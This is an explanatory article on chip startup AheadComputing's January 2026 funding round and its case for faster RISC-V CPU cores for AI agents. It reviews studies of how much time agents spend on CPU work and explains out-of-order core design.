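# AheadComputing's $30 million round and its plan for a faster CPU for AI workloads

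## The January 2026 funding round and the company

AheadComputing is a chip-design company in Portland, Oregon. Four former Intel engineers started it in July 2024 to design a faster central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and ordinary programs. The company designs the part of a CPU that does the computing and, rather than manufacture chips itself, plans to license that design to other companies for use in theirs.

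On 21 January 2026, AheadComputing announced that it had raised another $30 million, bringing its total funding to $53 million by its own count. The company argues that AI needs better CPUs as well as graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that have received most of the attention in the AI boom. It says the need for better CPUs will grow as people hand more work to AI agents. In these programs, a language model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next one.

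### The money

The investment firms Eclipse, Toyota Ventures and Cambium co-led the round, and Corner, Trousdale Ventures, EPIQ, MESH and Stata also took part. Silicon Florist's *Portland startup AheadComputing raises $30 million* (2026) reported the round on 21 January. Copies of the press release published in Asia are dated 22 January.

A seed round is normally the first sizeable sum a startup raises from professional investors. They buy shares in a company that usually has nothing to sell yet, and the money has to last until the company has something to show, such as a prototype or a first customer. A company that gets that far typically raises a larger "Series A" round, then a Series B. A second seed round provides more money before the Series A. AheadComputing (2026) named this round "Seed2" and described the money as a "follow-on seed", and Eclipse's jobs page lists the company's stage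 as "Seed". These labels follow no fixed rule, and plenty of startups raise less than $30 million in a Series A, but "seed" fits a company whose first product was still in development.

The company said it would spend the money on research and development, software and test chips. Test chips are made in small runs so that engineers can check whether a design works and how fast it is. Before that, they have only simulations to go on. GeekWire reported the company's statement that its cores are faster and more efficient than existing ones for AI-heavy work. In January 2026 that statement described a design, because there was no product yet that a customer could buy and measure.

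Eleven months earlier, on 19 February 2025, AheadComputing (2025) announced $21.5 million in seed funding. Eclipse was the only lead investor, and Maverick Capital, Fundomo, EPIQ Capital Group and the chip designer Jim Keller took smaller shares. Only Eclipse and EPIQ are named as investors in both rounds. Two new firms agreed to co-lead the second round, which is a slightly better sign than more money from existing backers alone would have been. How much better is hard to tell, because the company gave no valuation for either round and an outsider cannot know whether the new investors paid more for their shares than Eclipse did in 2025.

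The two announced rounds add up to $51.5 million, not $53 million. Neither announcement accounts for the other $1.5 million.

### What the company designs

A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, and training or running a neural network consists mostly of such operations. A CPU has far fewer units, but each can work through long, branching sequences of different instructions. Computers for AI contain both. SiliconANGLE's *AheadComputing lands $30M to build RISC-V processors for AI data centers* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, in which Vera is the CPU and Rubin is the GPU. According to GeekWire, the CPU manages data movement, runs core software and handles tasks that do not divide easily.

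AheadComputing is focusing on those tasks. A modern CPU contains several cores, independent processing units that each run one thread of a program (or two, with multithreading). If a thousand photographs need shrinking, ten cores can take a hundred each and finish in roughly a tenth of the time one core would need. But if every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, nine of the ten cores have nothing to do, and only a faster core can finish the work sooner. Engineers use the term "per-core performance" for how fast one core completes work that cannot be split. In TechRadar's *Startup formed by former Intel engineers*, chief executive Debbie Marr calls it "the cornerstone of multi-processor system efficiency".

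Every core implements an instruction set, the list of commands it can execute, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Software compiled for one instruction set will not run directly on a processor built for another. Intel and AMD use x86, and nearly all phones use Arm. AheadComputing has chosen RISC-V, an open standard that anyone may implement without paying a licence fee.

An instruction set defines what a core must do, and the microarchitecture is how the core does it. Two cores with the same instruction set can have very different microarchitectures. One simple difference is the length of the pipeline, the series of stages each instruction passes through. Lighterra's *Modern Microprocessors* lists 12 stages for Intel's Pentium Pro, 10 for AMD's Athlon and 14 for Intel's later Core 2, all of which are x86 processors. RISC-V is free for AheadComputing and its rivals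 alike, so the company has to sell its microarchitecture, and the speed it promises depends on that design.

AheadComputing sells its core designs as intellectual property (IP), so the customer gets the design of a core, not a chip. The customer's engineers combine it with memory controllers, connections and whatever else their product needs, then pay a factory to make the result. TechRadar compares the plan with that of Arm, the British company that has licensed core designs to other firms for decades. AheadComputing calls itself an IP design house in both of its funding announcements, but Cherney reported for Reuters in February 2025 that it planned to build "technology and chips". Eclipse now describes a plan that starts with core IP and moves on to chiplets, which are small dies that a manufacturer joins in one package to make a larger processor.

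### The founders and their staff

All four founders came from Intel's Advanced Architecture Development Group. Marr was its chief architect and an Intel Fellow, one of the company's highest technical ranks. Clarke reports in *Intel CPU architects leave to form RISC-V startup* that she spent 33 years at Intel, but she told SiliconANGLE it was 35. A SemiWiki forum post by hist78, *Everyone deserves a better computer, AheadComputing creates compelling RISC-V core IP*, reproduces the longer biographies from the company's website. According to these, Marr worked on products from the 386SL to Intel's latest. She was the server architect of the Pentium Pro, and she took Hyper-Threading, Intel's version of running two threads on one core, from concept to product in the Pentium 4. Although she is known in the industry for CPUs, she also spent seven years in Intel's research labs, where she directed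 work on machine learning and on ways to speed it up with CPUs, GPUs and other chips.

Srikanth Srinivasan led the group's front-end team, which worked on how a core fetches and decodes instructions, and its back-end team, which worked on how the core executes them. Mark Dechene, who had been at Intel for 16 years, led the team for memory execution, the part of the core that loads and stores data. Jonathan Pearce, who had been there for 22 years, worked on power, performance, chip area, instruction sets and microarchitecture, and had earlier led a research project on a new kind of processor for AI and scientific computing.

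Three of the four worked on Haswell, Intel's fourth-generation Core processor, with Marr as chief architect and Srinivasan and Dechene on the team. Dechene also worked on several of Intel's smaller, lower-power cores, including Tremont and Skymont. Their record shows that they can get a complicated core designed and into volume production at a company with its own factories and thousands of engineers, but not whether they can do it at a startup.

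The main account of why the four left Intel comes from Eclipse, an investor in their new company. Its *A Breakthrough in Processing Power* says they wanted to redesign the processor from inside Intel, pitched the idea and were turned down. They introduced the company on 18 July 2024, a couple of weeks before Intel announced some 15,000 job cuts. Tom's Hardware's *Senior Intel CPU architects splinter to develop RISC-V processors* described a sparse early website with the founders' biographies, one blog post, a call for recruits and an invitation to meet the team over drinks on Tuesdays at a roadhouse in Hillsboro, the Portland suburb where Intel has its largest Oregon sites. Clarke saw no indication of where funding would come from.

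By February 2025 the company had 40 employees, and it said it had grown from four in five months. Rogoway (2025), in *Intel alumni raise $21.5 million for Portland computing startup*, looked through staff profiles on social networks and found that the vast majority had worked at Intel. By January 2026 it had nearly 120 employees. Marr put their combined experience of CPU design at over 1,000 years, an average of eight or nine years each.

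Most of the money is for paying a staff of that size. If each employee costs the company $200,000 a year (a guess, and probably a low one for senior chip designers), payroll alone comes to about $24 million a year, and the January round covers about fifteen months of it. The company also has to pay for test chips and design software.

Jim Keller is the best-known person involved with the company, though he is not a founder. He has designed processors at Apple, AMD, Tesla and Intel, and is chief executive of Tenstorrent, which makes AI processors and RISC-V cores. He invested his own money in the February 2025 round and announced later that month that he had joined the board, as Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller joins ex-Intel chip designers in RISC-V startup* reported. GeekWire mentions the appointment in its story on the 2026 round, which can make it look more recent. Keller was at Intel for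 part of the time that Marr ran the architecture group, so he had some chance to judge her work firsthand.

Keller's backing has some value, but it is not independent. The January press release includes warm praise from Keller and from Greg Reichow, a partner at Eclipse, who both sit on AheadComputing's board. Tenstorrent is one of the company's development partners, and Eclipse has also invested in Tenstorrent. Most of the people who publicly vouch for the design have a financial stake in the company or do business with it. *Ex-Intel engineers are developing the biggest, baddest CPU in the world*, a more detached article in PC Gamer, describes the team's background as strong, calls the company a "slow burn", and speculates that a larger firm would buy it if the core turned out well, as Qualcomm bought the CPU startup Nuvia.

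### The claim

AheadComputing argues that AI work is moving from training models to inference (running a trained model to get answers) and agents, and that this shift makes the speed of each CPU core a priority for the whole industry. It says existing designs cannot supply that speed, but a new microarchitecture based on RISC-V can.

AheadComputing's plan could fail for several reasons. An agent may spend most of its time waiting for the model on the GPU, in which case a faster CPU would save little time. The CPU work may split well across cores, so that buyers would do better with more cores than with faster ones. Or the demand may exist, but Intel, AMD, Arm or Nvidia may meet it first.

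The figures in the company's announcements do little to show that AI workloads need a faster CPU. In 2026 it cited a forecast that AI will make up 70% of data-centre workloads by 2030. SiliconANGLE attributes the forecast to the consultancy McKinsey and describes it as a share of demand for computing power. Both versions cover AI as a whole, and GPUs could absorb most of it. In 2025 the company cited a finding that 82% of organisations had had performance problems with their AI workloads in the past year. SiliconANGLE's *RISC-V chip startup AheadComputing raises $21.5M to fix CPU bottlenecks* (2025) traces the finding to a report by Flexential. The main causes were shortages of bandwidth and limits on data processing. A faster core does not by itself fix a shortage of bandwidth, which is a problem of moving data.

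The company's reasoning also changed between the rounds. In February 2025, it argued that many everyday AI applications, and the programs that AI coding tools write, do not split well across cores. That announcement did not mention agents, but by January 2026 they were central to the company's argument. The engineering goal, a faster single core, was the same both times, so the company decided what to build before it settled on its present account of who needs it.

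## What the CPU does when an AI agent works

A faster CPU speeds up an agent only when the agent is waiting for the CPU, and it may instead be waiting for a GPU, a website, a disk or the person who set the task. Several research groups timed agents in 2025 and 2026 and found that tools took between 2% and almost 90% of the total time. Much of this spread comes from differences in the work the agents did, but the groups also counted different things as CPU work.

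### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, which is an ordinary program that passes messages between the model, the tools and the developer. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the tools run on the developer's own computer or a rented server and the harness reaches the model over the internet. An agent therefore uses one set of CPUs to run the tools and another beside the GPUs in the model provider's data centre.

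The turn begins when the harness combines the developer's request, the conversation so far and the contents of any files it has opened into a prompt, which it sends to the provider. A CPU there tokenizes the text, cutting it into short pieces (tokens) and replacing each with a number the model can process. Partway through a session, the prompt is long. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about eight months of logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The median call to the model carried about 119,000 tokens of earlier material and only 875 new ones.

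The GPU can usually skip the earlier material because the provider stores the results of its previous calculations. But *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) describes tests in which the CPU tokenized the whole accumulated text every time, so tokenization took longer as the conversation grew. The CPU also sends the GPU its instructions. When too many jobs compete for the CPU's cores, those instructions arrive late and expensive GPUs sit idle.

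After the GPU processes the new tokens, it generates the reply one token at a time. The median reply in Zhu and colleagues' logs was 214 tokens long and took about five seconds. Most replies in the middle of a task are tool calls rather than answers. A tool call is short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the command that runs the project's tests.

The harness parses this text and starts the tool as a separate process, usually inside a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment with its own files, so a mistaken command cannot damage the rest of the machine. Creating one can be slow. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 software engineering tasks and found that setting up the container and starting the agent took 31 to 48% of total task time. Most of this delay came from adjusting file ownership in container images of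 2.9 to 17.3 GB. This setup happens once per task, not on every turn.

Between tool calls, the operator can leave the sandbox running or suspend it until the next call. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at Amazon's prices. Suspending the sandbox after every call cut the charge for computing time by 65%, but the fees for saving and restoring its state raised the total bill to 4.9 times that of a sandbox left running.

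The tool then runs. Reading a file takes milliseconds, while a large test suite can take minutes. The harness adds the output to the conversation and sends it to the model to begin the next turn. An average request in the logs of Zhu and colleagues took about nine model calls and eleven tool calls.

Most of these steps have to run in order. The GPU cannot start until the CPU has tokenized the prompt, the tool cannot start until the model has generated the call, and the model cannot choose its next action until it has the tool's result. For a single ag, the CPU and GPU therefore mostly take turns, and the task takes about as long as its steps added together. A model can call several tools at once, but the average was only 1.2 tool calls per step. More work can overlap within a step, since a test suite may run on several cores, and between agents, since a server's CPU can run one agent's tests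 while the GPU generates another agent's reply.

### The Georgia Tech and Intel study

*A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025) is an early and much-cited argument that the CPU deserves more attention. The current version covers five workloads on two machines. One machine pairs a 64-core Intel Granite Rapids CPU with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The other pairs Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU with its H200 GPU, which ran the models faster than the RTX Pro 6000.

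In the first workload, a program searches a 115 GB collection of web text for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a model, which writes the answer. The search is exact, so it compares the question with every entry instead of using a faster approximate method. It has to run on the CPU because the collection does not fit in the GPU's memory. This retrieval took 81 to 83% of the time on the first machine and up to 89% on the second.

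The second workload is SWE-Agent, a coding agent that runs Bash commands and Python programs. Running code took 25 to 38% of its time on the first machine and as much as 65% on the second. The third is Toolformer, in which a small model solves mathematics problems using the online calculator WolframAlpha. Running the model took 88% of the time on the first machine and 77% on the second.

The other two workloads mix computing with internet access. ChemCrow is a chemistry assistant that searches for scientific papers and reads them. In an earlier version of the study, which used different hardware, the literature search took 4 to 10 seconds of runs lasting 13 to 19 seconds. The last workload, built with the LangChain framework, searches the web, runs a program on the CPU to summarize the pages, and passes the summary to a model. In those earlier tests, the web search took up to 4.2 seconds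 and the summarizing up to 3.5 seconds.

The coding figures show how a faster GPU moves the bottleneck to the CPU. Take a run of 100 seconds in which the model works for 62 seconds and the agent's code runs for 38. With 128 requests in progress, Raj and colleagues found that the H200 ran SWE-Agent's model 2.8 times as fast as the RTX Pro 6000 did. At that rate the model's 62 seconds shrink to 22, while the code still takes 38. The whole run now lasts 60 seconds, and the code's share has risen from 38% to 63%, close to the highest share measured on the second machine. The CPU has not become any slower, but it now accounts for most of the remaining time, so the next improvement to the GPU will bring a smaller gain than the last one. (This is only a rough check, since the two machines also had different CPUs.)

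The same arithmetic fits Toolformer. The share of time spent outside the model rose from 12% to 23%, about what one would expect if the model ran 2.2 times as fast and the calculator took as long as before. But the calculator is WolframAlpha, a web service. The agent's CPU sends a short message and waits for WolframAlpha's computers to reply, so a better CPU in the agent's server would save almost none of that 23%.

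Heavier load slowed the CPU's work more than the GPU's. When the number of simultaneous requests rose from 64 to 128, there were more programs than cores. The average Bash step in SWE-Agent took 53% longer on the Intel CPU and 94% longer on Grace, while the model's step took only 18% longer on the RTX Pro 6000 and 6% longer on the H200. On the second machine, the CPU's share of the energy used above idle was about 61% for document retrieval. For SWE-Agent, it was 10 to 16% with a handful of requests and 33% with 128.

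The most quoted figure from this work, that tool processing on CPUs can take up to 90.6% of the total time, comes from the paper's earlier version. It is for document retrieval on a 48-core Intel Emerald Rapids CPU with Nvidia's B200 GPU, with a collection of 305 GB rather than 115 GB. Document retrieval is also a poor example of an agent, because the program follows a fixed script that searches once and calls the model once, so the model never chooses an action. The paper classifies only SWE-Agent and ChemCrow as working through many steps under the model's control. The coding range of 25 to 65% is better evidence about the agents AheadComputing has in mind.

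Two of the current version's authors work at Intel, which sells server CPUs, and Raj did the original work during an internship there. A bigger limitation than these affiliations is that none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. A larger model on the same GPU would take longer to produce each token, so the CPU's share would fall. But commercial providers spread their large models over many GPUs to keep them fast, so the study does not show what the CPU's share would be for the agents most people use.

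### Later measurements

The emphasis is nearly the opposite in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), although one of Raj's Intel co-authors also worked on it. The researchers ran Claude Code with two open models, of 27 and 31 billion parameters, on a pair of Nvidia H100 GPUs. Across five sets of tasks, running the model took 71 to 98% of the time. The tools' share peaked at 29% on a set of general research questions, where the agents spent much of their tool time searching the web and fetching pages.

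Harnesses also differ in how much of a run is spent waiting for the model. Hong (2026), in *AgentLens*, gave the same 11 coding tasks to ten agent frameworks, which are software kits for building harnesses. All ran on one large Intel server and used a DeepSeek model over the internet. Waiting for the model took from 47% of the run in Agno to 78% in OpenAI's Swarm. Park and colleagues used Aries, a measuring system they built, to time three open-source harnesses with a model running on their own H100.

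| Study | What ran | Tools' share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | SWE-Agent on two machines | 25–38%, and up to 65% with the faster GPU |
| Choi and colleagues | Coding agent with Gemini 3 Flash | 39% on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex in daily use | 60% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Code with a small Claude or GLM model | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for start-up |
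| Yuan and colleagues | Claude Code on software and terminal tasks | up to 18% |
| Park and colleagues | Three harnesses on coding and research tasks | 13–48% |
| Hong | Ten frameworks on the same coding tasks | 22–43% |

Tools usually took less than half of the time, but seldom so little that a buyer could ignore them. The highest average, from the only study of developers' everyday work, may favour AheadComputing less than it first appears to, because it rests on a small number of very long calls. The median tool call in that study's logs lasted 0.3 seconds, while the 4% of calls that lasted more than a minute took 85% of all tool time.

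The framework comparison also shows that some of the CPU's work is avoidable. On identical tasks, Hong counted a median of 117 program launches per tool call in MetaGPT and 3 in CAMEL. MetaGPT spent 76% of its CPU time in the operating system's kernel, which handles jobs such as creating processes and assigning memory. The median Python call took about 30 milliseconds in MetaGPT and 333 in LangGraph. A company with this kind of overhead could buy faster processors, but changing or rewriting its framework may well be cheaper.

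### Computing and waiting

The shares in the table are of elapsed, or wall-clock, time. CPU time counts only the time a core spends executing a program's instructions. If a tool runs for ten seconds and spends eight of them waiting for a download, its CPU time is two seconds, and a core twice as fast would save one second.

The long calls in Zhu and colleagues' logs include a lot of waiting. One of Claude Code's tools asks the developer a question and waits for the answer. Another starts a second agent, so its "tool time" includes the time that agent spends waiting for its own model. In Codex, one tool that mostly waits for an earlier command to finish accounted for 89% of tool time. That command might have been compiling code on a CPU, training a model on a GPU or downloading a file, and the logs do not record which.

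Choi and colleagues separated the kinds of waiting more carefully. They timed three sorts of agent on a rented server and split each run into waiting for the model, waiting for web services and running tools locally. An agent that searched a local copy of Wikipedia spent 62% of its time on local work. Web-searching agents spent only 10.5% of their time on it, because they spent about half waiting for web services. Coding agents spent 39% on local work. Over the whole run, CPU use averaged 86% of one core for local retrieval, 14% for web search and 22% for coding.

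These averages give a rough upper limit on the time a faster processor could save. In a 100-second coding task, the tools use about 22 seconds of CPU time. A core twice as fast would save at most 11 seconds, or less if some of the work already ran on several cores. The limit per 100 seconds is 7 seconds for web search and 43 for local retrieval. Zheng and colleagues measured lower CPU use in their coding tasks, 7.6 to 13.2% of one core, which would put the limit at 4 to 7 seconds. These estimates leave out the CPUs that work beside the GPUs, tokenizing text and issuing the GPUs' instructions.

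Low averages can hide short periods of intense work. Park and colleagues obtained records from a commercial platform run by Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, covering about 100 sandboxes over an eight-hour working day. CPU use was spiky. The records give one reading a minute, however, and the company rescaled the values to hide the true amounts, so they cannot show how a tool call of less than a second behaves. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement in their own laboratory with a reading every second. There the CPU was idle more than 80% of the time overall, but less than 20% of the time while a tool was running. (Two of the authors work at AMD, another seller of server CPUs.)

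Hong found the same contrast by dividing the CPU time of each tool call by its duration. A result of 1 means the call kept one core busy throughout. The median ranged from 0.68 in CrewAI to 1.41 in CAMEL, and most frameworks were at or above 1. So a typical tool call keeps a core busy for a short burst, and then the CPU has little to do until the model replies.

That finding can be reconciled with the average from Choi and colleagues, whose coding tools kept only a little over half a core busy while they ran. A median counts every call equally, and most calls are short, whereas an average over time gives most of its weight to long calls, which can involve a lot of waiting. In Hong's tests, successful runs of pip, the program that installs Python packages, lasted about 4 seconds and used about 1 second of CPU time. A core twice as fast would shorten such an installation by about half a second,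 and the other 3 seconds or so presumably depend on the network and the disk. A search through files with the program grep took 3 milliseconds, too little for anyone to notice an improvement.

All these estimates are for one agent with a machine largely to itself. On a shared server, an agent may also have to wait for a core. When Choi and colleagues raised the rate of requests from one every two seconds to six a second, local retrieval took 10 to 13 times as long, while web search slowed by half at most. Short programming puzzles did not slow down, but repairs to real software projects took 2.4 times as long once the tools had filled every core. A third set of coding tasks took 6.4 times as long, mainly because of the disk. Even at the lowest rate of requests, it was already writing about 200 MB a second, close to its limit of 207.

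## How a single CPU core is made faster

The time savings calculated from Choi and colleagues' tests assume a core twice as fast, but CPU designers seldom double a core's speed in one step. Intel's Golden Cove, a larger core released in 2021, did 19% more work per clock cycle than its predecessor, according to HWCooling's *Fruits of wider core*. Doubling a core's speed takes four gains of that size.

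### The Iron Law

The time a core needs to run a program depends on how many instructions the program contains, how many of them the core completes in an average clock cycle (the IPC), and how many cycles it runs through each second (the frequency). Engineers call this relation the Iron Law of processor performance:

time = instructions ÷ (IPC × frequency)

A program of 12 billion instructions takes 1 second on a core that averages 3 instructions per cycle (IPC) at 4 GHz, or 4 billion cycles per second. If designers raise the IPC to 4.5, the same program takes 0.67 seconds. They would have to run the core at 6 GHz to get the same gain from frequency alone.

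A buyer can learn little about a processor's speed from its frequency without also knowing its instructions per cycle (IPC). The University of San Francisco's lecture notes *Advanced Architecture* give an example from 1997, when a 250 MHz MIPS R10000 outperformed a 300 MHz Pentium II on integer benchmarks. Comparing IPC can also mislead, because processors with different instruction sets may need different numbers of instructions for the same job. In a video-encoding test described in Chips and Cheese's *A RISC-V Progress Check*, SiFive's P550, a RISC-V core, came close to its maximum IPC of 3 but was far slower than its x86 and Arm rivals because it had to execute many more instructions.

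### Why frequency has nearly stopped rising

A clock cycle has to be long enough for signals to pass through one stage of the pipeline, so designers can shorten the cycle by dividing the work into more, smaller stages. According to Lighterra, a modern stage is about 12 to 25 logic gates deep, plus another 3 to 5 for the latch, the circuit that holds the result until the next cycle. If a stage has 20 gates and a latch worth 4, halving the logic leaves the latch the same size and reduces the total from 24 to 14, so the clock can run about 1.7 times as fast. A longer pipeline also holds more unfinished work, which the core has to discard whenever it has started on the wrong instructions.

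Heat is a harder limit. A core's switching power is roughly proportional to its frequency times the square of its voltage, and near the top of its range a core needs a higher voltage to switch faster. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of frequency. Going from 4 to 6 GHz would then multiply power by about 3.4, so a core that drew 10 watts would draw about 34, all of which turns to heat in a few square millimetres of silicon.

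Until the mid-2000s, each new generation of transistors ran at a lower voltage, so designers could raise the frequency without much extra heat. Then voltages almost stopped falling, because transistors built for lower voltages leaked too much current when off. Intel had planned for processors at 10 GHz and beyond, according to PC Gamer, but added cores instead. Its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004. Twenty years later, AMD's Zen 5 desktop processors peaked at 5.7 GHz, which is 50% higher. Server processors usually run slower than that, because a hundred or more cores may share one power budget. Most of the room for a faster core is therefore in instructions per cycle (IPC).

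### Inside an out-of-order core

Suppose a program adds up the value of a shop's orders. For each order it runs six instructions: load the price, load the quantity, multiply them, add the result to a running total, move to the next order, and go back to the start if any orders remain. An in-order core starts instructions in this sequence. If the price is in main memory, it can take several hundred cycles to arrive, and the core stops at the multiplication until it does.

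An out-of-order core carries on with any instructions that do not need the missing price, including the loads for later orders, so that the waits overlap. It then makes the results final in the original sequence, and the program gives the same answer as before. All fast CPUs now work this way, but they differ greatly in how much they can do at once. Chips and Cheese list these sizes for two RISC-V cores and for AMD's Zen 5:

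| | SiFive P550 | T-Head C910 | AMD Zen 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width (most instructions per cycle) | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Reorder buffer | 96 entries | 192 entries | 448 entries |
| L1 caches, instructions and data | 32 and 32 KB | 64 and 64 KB | 32 and 48 KB |
| L2 cache | 256 KB | 1 MB | 1 MB |
| L3 cache | 4 MB | none | 32 MB |

(The figures for Zen 5's width and for all three buffers count micro-operations, the simpler steps into which a core translates instructions.)

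The core's first task is branch prediction. A branch is an instruction that may make the program jump to another place in its code. The core cannot determine where a branch leads until it executes it, often a dozen or more cycles after fetching it. Rather than wait, it predicts where the branch will lead, mainly from the outcomes of earlier branches. If the prediction is wrong, the core has to discard every instruction it fetched after the branch and start again from the right place.

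The branch in the shop's program is easy to predict because it goes the same way for every order but the last. Many branches in ordinary code are harder to predict, and a core that works further ahead has to predict more of them correctly in a row. If one instruction in six is a branch, 96 instructions contain 16 branches and 448 contain about 75. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has an 85% chance of getting 16 right in a row, but only a 47% chance of getting 75 right. If designers enlarge a core without improving its predictor, the core will throw away much of the extra work it takes on.

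Mispredictions also reduce the gain from greater width. A core that would average 3 instructions per cycle if it predicted every branch correctly would run 1,000 instructions in 333 cycles. Five mispredictions that add 15 cycles each bring the total to 408. If designers double the width and the core can use all of it, the instructions take 167 cycles, but the mispredictions still add 75. The total is 242, which makes the core 1.7 times as fast.

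Next the core fetches the predicted instructions from its instruction cache, a small, fast memory, and decodes them into micro-operations. Fetching more bytes at once helps only until a branch jumps elsewhere, because the program skips the bytes after the branch. A large program may also overflow the cache and leave the decoders idle. HWCooling reports that Intel's main cores had four decoders from Core 2 in 2006 until Golden Cove, which has six. Before Golden Cove, Intel had added a cache of decoded micro-operations so that a core could skip the decoders for code it had recently run. Golden Cove's 19% gain came with 50% more decoders, but Intel also enlarged other parts of the core.

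Renaming deals with a shortage of registers, the slots that hold values during a calculation. A RISC-V program has 32 of them for whole numbers and reuses them constantly. In the shop's program, every price goes into the same register, so without renaming the core could not load a second price until it had finished with the first. Renaming puts each new value in its own slot from a larger, hidden set. The work of renaming grows faster than the width, because the core must check whether each instruction in a group needs the result of any earlier one. A group of three instructions has 3 pairs to check, and a group of eight has 28.

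The reorder buffer keeps renamed instructions in program order until they finish, and its size limits how far ahead the core can work. The P550's 96 entries hold 16 orders and Zen 5's 448 hold about 75, so Zen 5 can request many more prices while waiting for the first. But at eight entries per cycle, 448 entries fill up in 56 cycles, which is about as long as it takes to fetch a price from the L3 cache. If the price has to come from main memory and takes 400 cycles, the core fills its buffer and then waits for more than 300. A bigger buffer also helps only if the rest of the core can make use of it. T-Head's C910 has twice the P550's entries and ran at a higher frequency, yet it won none of Chips and Cheese's integer tests against the P550.

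Instructions waiting in the buffer also sit in a scheduler. Each cycle, the scheduler picks some instructions whose inputs are ready and sends them to the execution units, which add, multiply, work on vectors (several numbers at once) or load and store data. More units let more instructions run together if the program has enough independent ones. The shop's running total is a chain, because each addition needs the result of the one before. A million orders therefore take at least a million cycles, and with six instructions per order, the IPC cannot exceed 6, however wide the core is. A compiler can sometimes break up such a chain by keeping several subtotals. A larger scheduler is harder to build, because it has to match each new result against all the waiting instructions within one cycle.

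Caches shorten waits for data. On a typical modern core, a value from the L1 data cache arrives in 4 or 5 cycles, one from L2 in about 15 and one from L3 in about 50. A larger cache holds more but takes longer to search, so designers use several levels instead of one big cache. They also add prefetchers, circuits that detect a pattern in the addresses a program uses and fetch the next ones early. A prefetcher would work well on the shop's orders if they were stored one after another in memory. Prefetchers and big reorder buffers help much less when each item contains the address of the next, because the core cannot start the second load until the first has finished.

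The last step is retirement, in which the core makes results final in program order and frees their entries in the buffer. The core can undo any instruction that hasn't retired, which is how it recovers from a wrong prediction. Retiring more instructions per cycle helps clear the backlog after a long wait, but it doesn't shorten the wait when the instruction at the head of the buffer is waiting for memory.

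Because of these stalls, real programs use only part of a core's width. Tom's Hardware's *Intel files patent for 'Software Defined Supercore'* puts the sustained IPC of modern x86 processors at between 2 and 4 on general work, a quarter to a half of Zen 5's maximum. Chips and Cheese's rule of thumb is that a wider core will probably help a program whose IPC is already close to the core's width, while a program with low IPC is more likely to gain from better branch prediction or faster access to memory.

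### What a larger core costs

A wide core takes up a lot of silicon and draws a lot of power at high frequencies, according to heise online's *Intel plans virtual "super processor cores"*. Intel's performance cores take up almost four times the area of its efficiency cores, which are much slower on a single thread.

Fred Pollack, an Intel engineer, observed in the 1990s that the performance of a new core design rises roughly with the square root of its complexity, or of its area if the manufacturing process stays the same. By Pollack's rule, a core four times as large is about twice as fast. The 50% gain in the Iron Law example would take a core 2.25 times as large.

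Under this rule, designers face a choice each time a new manufacturing process doubles the number of transistors that fit on a chip. They can double the number of cores, which doubles the speed of work that splits perfectly but does not speed up work that cannot be split. Or they can keep the same number of cores and make each twice as large, which speeds up both kinds of work by about 41%. The better choice for a given program depends on how much of it has to run in sequence, as Amdahl's law describes.

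Larger cores can still save power if they run more slowly. A core with 1.5 times the IPC matches the old core's speed at two thirds of its frequency. If the new core has 2.25 times the area, and would draw 2.25 times the power at the old frequency, lowering its voltage in step with the frequency multiplies that power by the cube of two thirds, which brings it to about 0.67 times the old core's power. Apple took this approach in 2020 with the M1, whose large cores decoded eight instructions per cycle but ran at only 3.2 GHz. A buyer who wants the highest possible speed doesn't get this saving, because the large core must then also run at a high frequency.

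### What AheadComputing has disclosed

Co-founder Jonathan Pearce argues for larger cores in a blog post titled "Everyone deserves a better computer". Pearce says adding cores brings smaller gains than it used to, so designers should use the extra transistors from each new manufacturing process to raise instructions per cycle (IPC). In a passage PC Gamer quotes, Pearce adds that doing this "intelligently" will improve performance "regardless of workload parallelism".

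The claim is right when the comparison is with an older chip that has the same number of cores. If the comparison is with a chip that spends the same transistors on extra cores, the claim holds only if AheadComputing can beat Pollack's rule, at least for work that splits well across cores. That is possible, because the rule summarizes past designs and is not a law of physics. A more accurate branch predictor, for example, can raise IPC without making the core much bigger. Marr told SiliconANGLE that people always think CPU performance has reached a limit and have always been wrong. But established companies have been looking for the same improvements for decades, and AheadComputing has not said what it has found that they missed.

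In February 2025 AheadComputing named three problems it wanted to overcome: per-core performance, the scaling of processors with many cores, and thermal density (the heat produced per square millimetre of a chip). Thermal density matters for a design like this because a busy core can overheat in one spot while the chip as a whole is within its power limit.

AheadComputing's job advertisements are more specific. In March, the company sought an engineer with experience of highly accurate branch prediction, high-bandwidth decoding and faster recovery after the core has to discard work (*Senior CPU Microarchitecture & Logic Design Engineer, Fetch and Decode*, 2026). *Senior CPU Microarchitecture & Logic Design Engineer, Out-of-Order Execution* (2026), posted the same day, covered renaming, scheduling, retirement and vector operations. In July, the company advertised for an architect with a thorough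 knowledge of out-of-order design to propose and prototype features. *Senior CPU Architect* (2026) listed prefetching, caches and the unit that loads and stores data among the possible specialities.

These are the parts of any large out-of-order core, and a team planning to make them bigger would be expected to emphasize prediction and recovery. Apple, AMD, Arm or Intel could have posted similar job advertisements. The advertisements show no sign of an unusual method, though a company would probably not reveal its best idea in a job posting.

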